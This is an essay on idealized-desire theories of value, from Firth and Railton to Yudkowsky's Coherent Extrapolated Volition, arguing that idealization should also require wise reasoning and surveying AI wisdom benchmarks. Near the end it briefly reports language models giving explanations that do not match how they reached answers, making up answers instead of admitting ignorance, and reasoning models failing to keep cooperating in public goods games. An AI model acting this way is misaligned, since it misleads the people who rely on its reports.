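Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. People can also fail to want something that would be good for them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may have no desire for it even though they would love it.

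Many philosophers who idealize believe that things are good for people only because people care about them. But if whatever a person wanted were automatically good for her, the woman could not be making a mistake. Idealization lets these philosophers say she is wrong by her own standards, because she would not want the marriage if she knew what it would be like.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists eight cases in which someone's present attitudes seem mistaken. In the simplest, Alfred just has his facts wrong. He wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Harriet's case is harder. She wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. She may know all the facts, so idealizing her means favoring one of her desires over another. Carlsmith thinks Alfred's case is basically the only one of the eight that is a simple mistake about how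 to get what one wants.

### Four philosophical versions

Sobel traces idealized accounts of well-being to John Stuart Mill, who thought the best judges of two options are people fully acquainted with both. Several twentieth-century philosophers developed the idea in more detail.

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal interests or passions that favor anyone, and is consistent. Firth excluded moral facts from the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define "right" using an observer who already knew what was right.

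In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether desires are rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts, without anyone persuading, rewarding or punishing them, and the desires that survive count as rational. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear after thinking often enough about how few dogs bite.

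Peter Railton's 1986 version works more like advice. He imagines a traveler called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, because the two have different needs. For example, a woman who knew everything about her illness would not need a second opinion, but she would want her uninformed self to get one.

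Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do. He uses an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a man loses a squash match and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would want the angry man to leave the court at once because he can't trust himself near his opponent.

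| Version | What the idealized person is like | What it is meant to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Knows and vividly imagines all nonmoral facts; impartial, dispassionate and consistent | Which acts are right |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Has thought repeatedly and vividly about the relevant available facts | Which desires are rational |
| Railton's advisor | Knows everything about the actual person's situation and reasons without error | What is good for that person |
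| Smith's fully rational self | Has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together | What that person has reason to do |

These versions could give different answers about a landlord who cares only about money. Railton's informed landlord might recommend a higher rent, since Railton asks what is good for the landlord rather than what is fair. Firth's observer would give the tenants' interests equal weight, but only because Firth made impartiality a condition. Smith expects fully rational people to agree about what to do, so his landlord would have to agree with the tenants. Nobody can check Smith's prediction, because no fully rational people exist.

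### From the diamond to humanity's wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is to have box B.

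Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone alive and to much harder questions, including what a powerful AI should do. The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict how their wishes would change if, for example, they learned new facts, thought for a year or had another fifty years to grow up. Yudkowsky describes the changes in four phrases.

"Knew more" covers the diamond. Fred gets the facts he was missing, and his request changes.

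"Thought faster" covers problems that people could solve if they had longer to think. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the phrase to include greater intelligence as well as speed, as if the person's brain had more neurons or computing power.

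"Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would rather not have. Fred now decides to kill a man named Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates no one. He would eventually stop believing in such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger. If his hatred faded, the thought of killing Steve would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

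Knowledge and intelligence alone might not have produced this result. Fred could learn why he wants to kill Steve and still want to do it. His wish to be a better man rules out the murder, so if he instead admired revenge and wished he were more ruthless, his idealized version might still want to kill Steve. Yudkowsky guesses that most people want to be better, but he calls his evidence for this worthless, and he accepts that a selfish majority could outvote a kind minority.

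"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should predict what people would become while influencing one another, not what each would become by making every decision alone. Yudkowsky wants the prediction to include the social influences that make people kinder, but he would let the AI leave out others, such as whatever makes trashy television appealing.

The AI would then look for wishes that people agree on, giving strong and consistent wishes more weight than weak and confused ones. Yudkowsky says that the firm preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh the muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but if each firm preference counted ten times as much as each muddled one, the smaller group would win by 1 (0.10 × 10) to 0.6 (0.60 × 1).

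He expects improved people to agree more than actual people do, since many disagreements come from factual errors or bad reasoning. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side in a feud wants the other to lose, whereas people who love everyone want much the same things. But some disagreements may grow when people understand more, as the Swedish twins' views on economic policy suggest.

### Spread, muddle and distance

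Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far the AI should trust its predictions. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee, the AI can't say whether that person wants one.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A muddled person would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
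- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B as soon as someone explained, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance volition, which means that Fred might need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, the actual person would find the volition incomprehensible.

The more remote a future self is from us, the less weight its wishes should carry, and this should weaken positive instructions more than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict,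 the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people dealing with one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". An AI that went further would have to predict much better than people do.

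### Why listen to the idealized version

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the watch can show the wrong time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a dying battery. Similarly, if desires determine what is good, there seems to be nothing that idealizing them could make them more accurate about.

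Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester might have her rinse her mouth between flavors and vary the order. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which flavor should win. This is a good defense of "knew more", but it is less convincing for conditions such as impartiality, which seem to change the person rather than help her understand her options.

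Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. To understand all of a person's options, though, an advisor may need feelings that the person lacks. For example, a tactless woman might keep pointing out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and may then want her to stop. But the woman may not care, because she lacks empathy. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

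One answer is that people have ideals as well as feelings. Beaulieu (1997) argues that a person's ideals are among the things that motivate them, so a theory based on motives can take those ideals into account. The tactless woman has a reason to listen if she would like to be a kinder friend, but Rosati's objection still applies if she has no such ideal.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the advice instead. He argues that an informed self could reasonably want the actual person to desire only things it could reliably explain to them. This keeps the advice understandable to the person but gives up some of the benefit of knowing more. Yudkowsky's distance is a weaker limit, because the AI could still act on a wish that nobody alive understood if it was predictable and widely shared enough.

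### Whether one mind could compare every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. The argument, which Rosati makes in a similar form, goes roughly like this:

1. To judge which life would be best for someone, the advisor must know what each possible life would be like.
2. For some lives, the only way to know this is to live them.
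3. Knowing about other lives makes it impossible to experience some lives as they really are.
4. So no single advisor can know what every life is like and compare them all.

A girl who might grow up in a closed religious community without ever hearing of another way to live illustrates the third step. An advisor who remembers living in a city can't experience life in that community as the girl would. The advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But after so many lives, the advisor might rank them differently at different times, and more information would not show which ranking was right.

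Rosati adds that the advisor would need a personality of her own to prefer one life to another. Suppose she must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. Normally, only certain kinds of people can fully appreciate each. To appreciate both, she would have to change character so completely that she would have no settled personality left on which to base a choice.

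The second step is the easiest to doubt. A nurse who has never had cancer knows that it is worse than a cold, and people choose careers sensibly without having tried them all. Norlin also points out that Rosati does not prove such an advisor is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require the advisor to know everything. A theory based on what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing might avoid these objections.

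This objection applies less to CEV than to Railton's theory, because Yudkowsky wrote "knew more" rather than "knew everything" and wants the AI to rely only on what it can predict with confidence. But the worry about identity remains. In one example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say how one should behave. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the people he might become, and thinks those people would probably design different AIs.

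### Many idealizations and no way to choose

Even if one mind could hold all the relevant information, there might be many possible versions of each person with such a mind. Carlsmith imagines that a version of himself with full information would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain why, though he says it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts there is any fact about which of them is right.

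The order in which people learn things may also matter. Suppose a novel with no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it first may dismiss every later book about helping others, while one who reads it last may not be persuaded by it. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, and people who had read them all could still end up with different values.

Someone therefore has to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing. The facts alone don't show how to balance simple principles against intuitions about particular cases. The choice could rest on the person's present attitudes, but people are often torn about what kind of person to become, and their views about this may be mistaken. Harriet's spite and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, so it is also unclear why the wish should automatically override the spite.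 The idealized self could choose the procedure, but this is circular because that self depends on which procedure is used. For example, brainwashing that made someone love paperclips could also make them grateful for the brainwashing.

Most reasonable ways of idealizing a person might lead to similar values in the end, but nobody knows whether they would. Even if their results differed in some ways, they could still rule out some choices. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats.

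In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests idealizing in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking the next. The first might be to remove urgent dangers so that people have time to think. This avoids trusting an incomprehensible mind straight away, but Christiano admits that even the early steps involve value judgments and could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith agrees that the approach is useful. He concludes that people can treat their possible selves as advisors but must still decide for themselves which to trust.

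### What information and speed leave open

Helen owns a flat and wants to evict her tenant, Omar, who lost his job and owes three months' rent. An improved Helen knows everything relevant about Omar's finances and the law, and can do a year's thinking in an afternoon. She will avoid some mistakes, such as evicting Omar when he is about to inherit enough to pay her. But this description does not settle several other things that affect her decision.

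Her decision may depend partly on what she pays attention to. She knows that Omar has lied to her twice and that his daughter has exams in June. If she keeps picturing the girl packing up her room, she may let them stay, but she may not if she keeps thinking about the lies. Even if she thinks about both, she still has to decide how much each matters. Thinking faster might just help her find more arguments for the eviction she already wants. In Perkins's research, people with higher IQs came up with more arguments for the side they already favored.

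She also has to decide how confident to be. More information should improve her estimate of Omar's chances of finding work, but she can't check a moral conclusion in the same way. If she concludes that she owes Omar nothing after ten steps of reasoning, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is .95¹⁰, or about 60%. A faster thinker might go on to fifty steps, and the chance would fall to about 8%. She could use her speed to check each step instead, but speed doesn't ensure that she will. If the conclusion seems cruel to her, she has to decide whether to trust the argument or her sense that it is cruel.

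Another open question is whose viewpoint counts. Helen could learn exactly how the eviction would feel to Omar and his daughter and still give it no weight. Yudkowsky's other two phrases could help, since Helen may wish she were more generous, or might become so after years of talking with tenants. Both depend on what she is already like and whom she would listen to.

The same question arises for CEV as a whole. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and include chimpanzees only if those people's improved wishes favored it. Until chimpanzees were included, their interests would count only as far as those people cared about them.

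## Whether idealization should require wisdom

More information and faster thinking don't determine what Helen will pay attention to, how sure she will be, or whether she will give Omar's interests any weight. A stricter kind of idealization would also require her to reason wisely. That would probably improve the result for most people, because they would have to look at a conflict from more than one side. But it can't make someone with no concern for others start to care about them, unless the requirement itself includes moral aims.

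### What the requirement would be

Under the stricter specification, an idealized person's wish counts only if the person has the relevant information, reasons quickly and accurately, and has used perspectival metacognition (seeking, comparing and balancing different viewpoints) on the question. Meeting this last condition means doing all six things on Johnson and colleagues' list, from admitting what they don't know to reconciling competing interests.

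The word "exercised" matters because people who can reason wisely often don't, especially about their own conflicts. Helen would therefore have to reason wisely about Omar, not just have a generally wise character.

The requirement covers how she reasons and leaves out the moral aspirations that the common wisdom model adds to perspectival metacognition.

### Victor's grudge

Eight years ago, a museum curator called Leila told the board that her colleague Victor had misdated five paintings. She was right about two of them, and Victor lost a promotion. Nobody knows why she went to the board instead of to him. Victor is now director. Leila's contract ends in June, and at 58 she is unlikely to find another post. He wants to let the contract expire.

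| | With information and speed | With wise reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Confirms that Leila reported him and which dates she got right | Confirms the same facts, and admits that he is guessing about her motives |
| His reason | "A director can't keep people he doesn't trust" | Asks whether he would say this about a curator who had corrected somebody else |
| Other people | Predicts how the staff and board will react, so that he can avoid trouble | Also considers what the job means to Leila, and what junior curators will learn if she loses it |
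| The options | Finds a reorganization that abolishes her post | Adds a review of her work by outsiders with no stake in the quarrel |
| What he wants | Leila gone, without a scandal | Her contract to depend on the review |

Both versions of Victor are equally clever and know the same facts, but they differ in how they treat his reason for wanting to be rid of Leila. If idealization gives him only information and speed, he can take that wish as settled and use his abilities to carry it out. If it also requires him to reason wisely, he has to test his reason on a case that does not involve him, and he realizes that he would have praised a curator who corrected someone else. He may still dislike Leila, but he can no longer tell himself that the problem is trust.

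Wise reasoning would not always save her job, since the outsiders might find her work poor. Information alone might have been enough if Victor had learned that somebody else reported him. Requiring wisdom as well as information makes the most difference when someone still holds a grudge after learning the facts.

### Reflecting better instead of more

Faster thinking could even make Victor worse, because he might spend the extra time going over his grievance. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius discusses a similar problem in ordinary life in her 2008 book *The Reflective Life*. On the *Books & Papers* page of her website, she writes that too much reflection is bad for people, given their psychological limits, and that they need to reflect better instead.

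Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reflective Life* explains that Tiberius describes how people should choose goods, without trying to say which ones. She defends four virtues: attentional flexibility, perspective, optimism and self-awareness. Attentional flexibility includes knowing when to stop reflecting, so that a father at his daughter's birthday party enjoys it instead of wondering whether he values his family enough. People with perspective remember what really matters to them, and don't overlook other people's much greater suffering because of a small injury of their own. Victor lacks perspective if he cares more about an old disappointment than about ending Leila's career.

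Tiberius defends these virtues by appealing to values people already have. Good reflection makes a person's values fit with each other and with what that person finds rewarding in practice. Victor presumably values accurate scholarship, which is hard to reconcile with punishing a colleague for correcting his dates. He can therefore fault his wish by his own standards.

This argument works only for people who want a life that can bear their own scrutiny. Tiberius accepts that not everyone has to want this, but she denies that the desire is arbitrary, because having it is part of being a reflective person. That may satisfy reflective people, but it gives Victor little reason to listen to a wiser version of himself if he is happy not to examine his motives.

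Her account also supports the requirement only indirectly because, according to the review, she rejects idealized versions of reflection and her advice is for people with ordinary limits. The reviewer also doubts that people need to understand others' viewpoints to gain perspective. A Taoist who thinks fame is worthless, for example, could learn to distrust every feeling of wounded pride. Victor could discount his anger in the same way without thinking about Leila, but he would be less likely to notice what losing the job would do to her.

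### A process that other people can check

To check whether an idealized person has good values, someone first has to decide which values are good. It is easier to agree on whether Victor considered Leila's side. Psychologists already score people's accounts of conflicts for humility, perspective-taking and the search for compromise, and computers can now do much of this work. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had language models score 347 North American adults' accounts of a conflict at work. The models agreed with expert human raters more than 80% of the time. For the best models, the median kappa was about .80, where

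kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters would agree on half of the accounts by chance, a kappa of .80 means that they actually agree on 90%.

A check on the process is only as reliable as the evidence of that process, however, and written accounts can mislead. Victor might decide to get rid of Leila and then write two thoughtful paragraphs about her. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that language models, too, often give explanations that do not match how they reached an answer.

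Johnson and colleagues have another reason to prefer building processes rather than values into AI systems. People disagree about values, and moral opinion has changed so much recently that today's values may be wrong too. An AI that treated them as final could hold back moral progress. Johnson and colleagues would rather teach AI systems good strategies, such as finding out what the conflicting moral standards are and not acting when an action might do harm by any of them. But a preference for inaction is itself a moral choice. A health service that followed it strictly might never start a vaccination campaign that some parents thought harmful.

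### Whether CEV already covers wisdom

Yudkowsky's third phrase, "were more the people we wished we were", may not remove the need for a separate wisdom requirement. If Victor wishes he were less bitter, CEV would remove the bitterness and probably reach much the same result as requiring wisdom. But he may wish he had been tougher on his rivals from the start, and CEV would then produce a Victor who dismisses Leila without hesitating. People also can't wish away faults they haven't noticed, and most people think they are less biased than others.

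The condition "had grown up farther together" could help, because other people would argue with Victor, but whether they made him wiser would depend on who they were. Years of conversation with other ambitious directors might only convince him that everyone settles old scores.

A separate wisdom requirement therefore matters most for people who don't want to be wiser, and they have the best reason to object to it. Like Rosati's tactless woman, Victor could ask why he should care what a version of himself with different habits of mind would want. One answer is that CEV already overrides wishes based on false beliefs, and that ignoring Leila's side of the story is a similar failing. The comparison is imperfect because Victor could ignore her side without believing anything false.

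### Whether "wise" smuggles in the answer

If people call reasoning wise only when they like its conclusion, requiring wisdom builds their own values into the idealized person. To avoid this, raters would have to score how someone reasoned without rewarding a particular answer.

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of how language models reason about moral dilemmas, provides some evidence that this is possible. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, people trained in moral philosophy listed at least 20 points that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each by importance. To check the lists for bias, other experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. Arguments for one conclusion averaged .53 and arguments for the other .55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

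However, the dilemmas were meant to have more than one defensible answer, so the result does not show that such scoring stays fair when one side is plainly wrong. It also does not show that everyone would have listed the same points, since about 83% of the 53 philosophy experts came from the United States, Britain and Canada.

Viewpoint balancing is the hardest of the six components to call neutral. It requires Victor to reconcile competing interests, which assumes that Leila's interests count. Psychologists' tests have a similar problem when they score compromise, and people from different cultures may disagree about when to compromise. A narrower requirement could make Victor find out what Leila stands to lose but leave open how much that should matter to him. It would be more neutral but easier for a ruthless person to satisfy.

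### Whether considering other viewpoints settles any values

A ruthless Victor could learn what Leila fears most and use it to make her resign, much as Nadia used what she had learned about Ruth to buy the bakery cheaply. Adding moral aspirations to the requirement would stop him. But then the good result would come from aims that somebody had put in, not ones discovered through wisdom.

The requirement could still help people who already care about others a little, as the later analysis of the nine-country survey suggests. Victor may have some concern for Leila that he rarely thinks about. If so, considering her side would bring out a value he already has.

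For someone with no concern for other people, the idealization needs a moral premise. Other versions have one too. Firth, for example, made his ideal observer impartial. The premise that other people's interests count for something assumes much less than a complete moral theory, and most people accept it. But a consistent egoist could reject it without making any mistake that perspectival metacognition would reveal. The objection is therefore correct on this point, since wise reasoning alone does not determine what a person will value.

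### Minds far outside the human range

Almost all the evidence on wise reasoning comes from people of ordinary ability, usually thinking about a problem for a few minutes. That evidence may not apply to a Victor who can do a year's thinking in an afternoon.

Johnson and colleagues are similarly unsure what wisdom would look like in an AI. They think people's metacognition largely serves to save mental effort, and that many human biases are side effects of this. An AI with far more computing power could think through problems that people handle with rules of thumb, so its wisdom might be very different from ours. But computing costs money, and simple rules work well for any mind that lacks complete information, so an AI's wisdom might instead be much like ours.

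The requirement specifies how very intelligent minds must reason, so it does not assume that they become wise by themselves, but it does assume that wise reasoning would still improve their wishes. The human evidence for this is thin. Wise reasoning about a past conflict correlated only about .08 with generosity. Idealizing people in small steps that they approve one at a time, as Christiano suggests, would reduce the risk but not remove it, because people may be unable to tell whether a mind that seems much wiser than theirs is wise or just persuasive.

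### What can become wise

One critic of CEV agrees that the wisdom people could gain should guide a powerful AI, but argues that nobody has a theory of what kind of thing can become wise. Suppose an AI tried to idealize a robot vacuum cleaner by giving it a floor plan of the whole Earth and a much better planning program. The robot would set out to vacuum the Earth without ever evaluating whether clean floors matter. People sometimes change their goals when they see more of the world, and CEV does not explain what enables them to do so.

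An AI's model of a person could have the same defect as the robot. One could imitate a person's writing a little with a table of how often each word follows another in their tweets, but no amount of improvement would turn that table into a wiser version of them. A much more detailed model might also lack whatever allows people to become wiser, and its designers would not know what to check for.

The world in which the modeled person gains experience also matters. Researchers who believed in astrology might build a simulated world in which the planets did control people's lives. Someone who spent centuries there would reasonably conclude that astrology is true. Designers today could build in their own mistaken beliefs without noticing. Odd advice would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because truly wise advice might also look odd. Designers could not simply hand these choices to another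 AI, because it would have to learn what they meant by wisdom from them, and they don't know.

Requiring perspectival metacognition answers part of this criticism. Designers would then look for a model that can represent its own ignorance and other people's viewpoints, which neither the robot nor the table of words can do. But the requirement does not explain how people's goals change when they think about their ignorance and other viewpoints.

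In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis attempts a more formal definition, in which wisdom consists of rules of thumb for judging other rules of thumb by predicting what would happen to someone who followed them. For example, a wise person might predict that anyone who never forgives an insult will end up with few friends. Wisdom of this kind would help Victor choose better rules for getting what he wants, but it might only make a robot vacuum cleaner better at cleaning.

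### An argument against making AI wise

The essay *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* defines wisdom differently, as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition. For example, an experienced firefighter may sense that a building is about to collapse without being able to say why. The essay's AI example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part suggests promising moves almost at once but can't explain them, while another works through what would happen after each move.

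The essay argues that people should not rely on an AI's intuitions while they are unsure whether to trust it. It would be safer to build an AI that reasons carefully in steps that people can check, and to let people supply the moral intuitions. The essay compares this to choosing the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues from widely shared intuitions to their consequences, over the Dalai Lama, whose insights are harder to verify.

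This is a good argument against trusting unexplained insights, but not against perspectival metacognition, whose steps a person or an AI can set out for others to examine. It adds to the worry about explanations made up afterward, since an AI could reach a view by intuition and then write a careful argument for it. The essay's own solution also depends on the moral intuitions that idealization was supposed to correct, including those of people like Victor.

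Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, argues for the opposite policy. Many people expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own intelligence. Leong would prefer groups of people and AI systems to repeatedly improve their wisdom, since wiser groups can better recognize good advice and question their assumptions. Leong also thinks reckless developers would be less interested in wisdom and less able to produce it. These arguments support researching the plan more than they show it would work. Leong deliberately leaves "wisdom" loosely defined, and a reckless company might be very interested in an AI that understood its rivals' points of view.

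### Letting people judge which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked ordinary people which values are wiser and combined the answers into a "moral graph" that developers could use to train an AI. This method does not need a model of an idealized person.

They tested it on 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot then interviewed participants about what the AI should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a card describing a value, such as helping the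 girl find people with more life experience to talk to. About 97% of participants reached the stage of having a card.

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. A language model wrote short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. For example, they thought it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

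The result was a network of 85 values with 100 links, each pointing from a value to one that most participants judged wiser. To rank the values, the researchers used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. A value scores higher if it beats values that themselves score well:

score = (1 − d)/N + d × (total received from the values it beats)

Here N is the number of values, d is usually .85, and each beaten value's score is split equally among the values that beat it. If participants judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, a simple count would tie B and C at one win each. PageRank puts C ahead because C beat B, which had beaten A. C gets about 47% of the total score, B 34% and A 18%.

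PageRank gives more weight to values that people reach after several steps of learning. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy", a value that came from a woman with relevant experience, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Nobody had told the system whom to treat as an expert. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

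The main weakness is that the language model wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with the model's opinions. The results would be more convincing if participants also rejected equally well-written stories in which the change went the other way. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the method is open to bias from the model, and that it does not suit conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses. Victor and Leila's conflict may be one of these.

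Participants also spent only about 15 minutes on the task, and nobody checked whether they had reasoned wisely. The moral graph therefore records what ordinary people consider a gain in wisdom. Its advantage over CEV is that living people can inspect and reject each step.

### Training and testing wise machines

Johnson and colleagues suggest training AI systems directly in wise reasoning. Developers usually reward a model for its answer, which may be right for the wrong reasons. They could also ask the model to state its strategy, and reward it only if both the strategy and the answer are right. For example, a model asked about a rare illness would earn nothing for a lucky diagnosis if it should have recognized that it needed a specialist.

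To test the result, they would start with the tasks psychologists give people and write new, detailed versions that the model could not have seen in training. Human experts or other models would score the reasoning. Some problems would concern the AI itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Because no test can cover everything in real life, they also recommend introducing such systems slowly.

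*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model changes its mind for good reasons. The test would ask the model for advice, then add either relevant news or mere pressure. A model that advised Victor to wait for the outside review should reconsider when the review arrives, but not when Victor asks again more angrily. A model whose first advice was wrong would get no credit for sticking to it. Piran has not yet shown that scores on the test predict how well models decide in practice.

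Existing tests cover only parts of wise reasoning, and they quickly go out of date. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that leading models released since early 2024 increasingly showed an ability to judge how likely they were to answer correctly and to act on that judgment. In early 2026, however, Johnson and colleagues wrote that models still often made up answers instead of admitting ignorance. That July, the review *Metacognition in LLMs* concluded that it was still unclear how extensive models' metacognitive abilities were.

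*MoReBench* comes closer to testing wise reasoning because it scores how models weigh moral considerations. In 2025, neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, science and coding predicted its score on this test. This suggests that general ability did not automatically bring good moral reasoning, but the test may have understated the models' knowledge.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave models the philosophers' task of listing what good reasoning about a dilemma should include. Three leading models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, although the same models had scored 68% to 72% when they answered the dilemmas. Four small models' lists covered 81% to 86%, compared with scores of 53% to 58% for their answers. Zhu and Lazar blame much of the gap on the test. They found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the test's rule against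 overly specific points, and rewriting those lists raised models' scores by about 18 points.

The small models seem to have contained almost as much knowledge about the dilemmas as the large ones but used less of it in their answers. Knowing the relevant considerations and using them may therefore be separate abilities in AI as well as in people. An answer can also list many considerations without showing any skill at weighing them.

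*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes public goods games in which models trained to reason at length often failed to keep cooperating, while ordinary models did better. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is evidence against assuming that faster or longer thinking is enough.

Anthropic made practical wisdom an explicit aim in the January 2026 constitution it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution defines good values as care for others and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them in real decisions. It therefore states moral aims openly instead of expecting wise reasoning to produce them. For now, Anthropic also tells Claude to put a higher priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight than on its own ethical judgment, because training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values.
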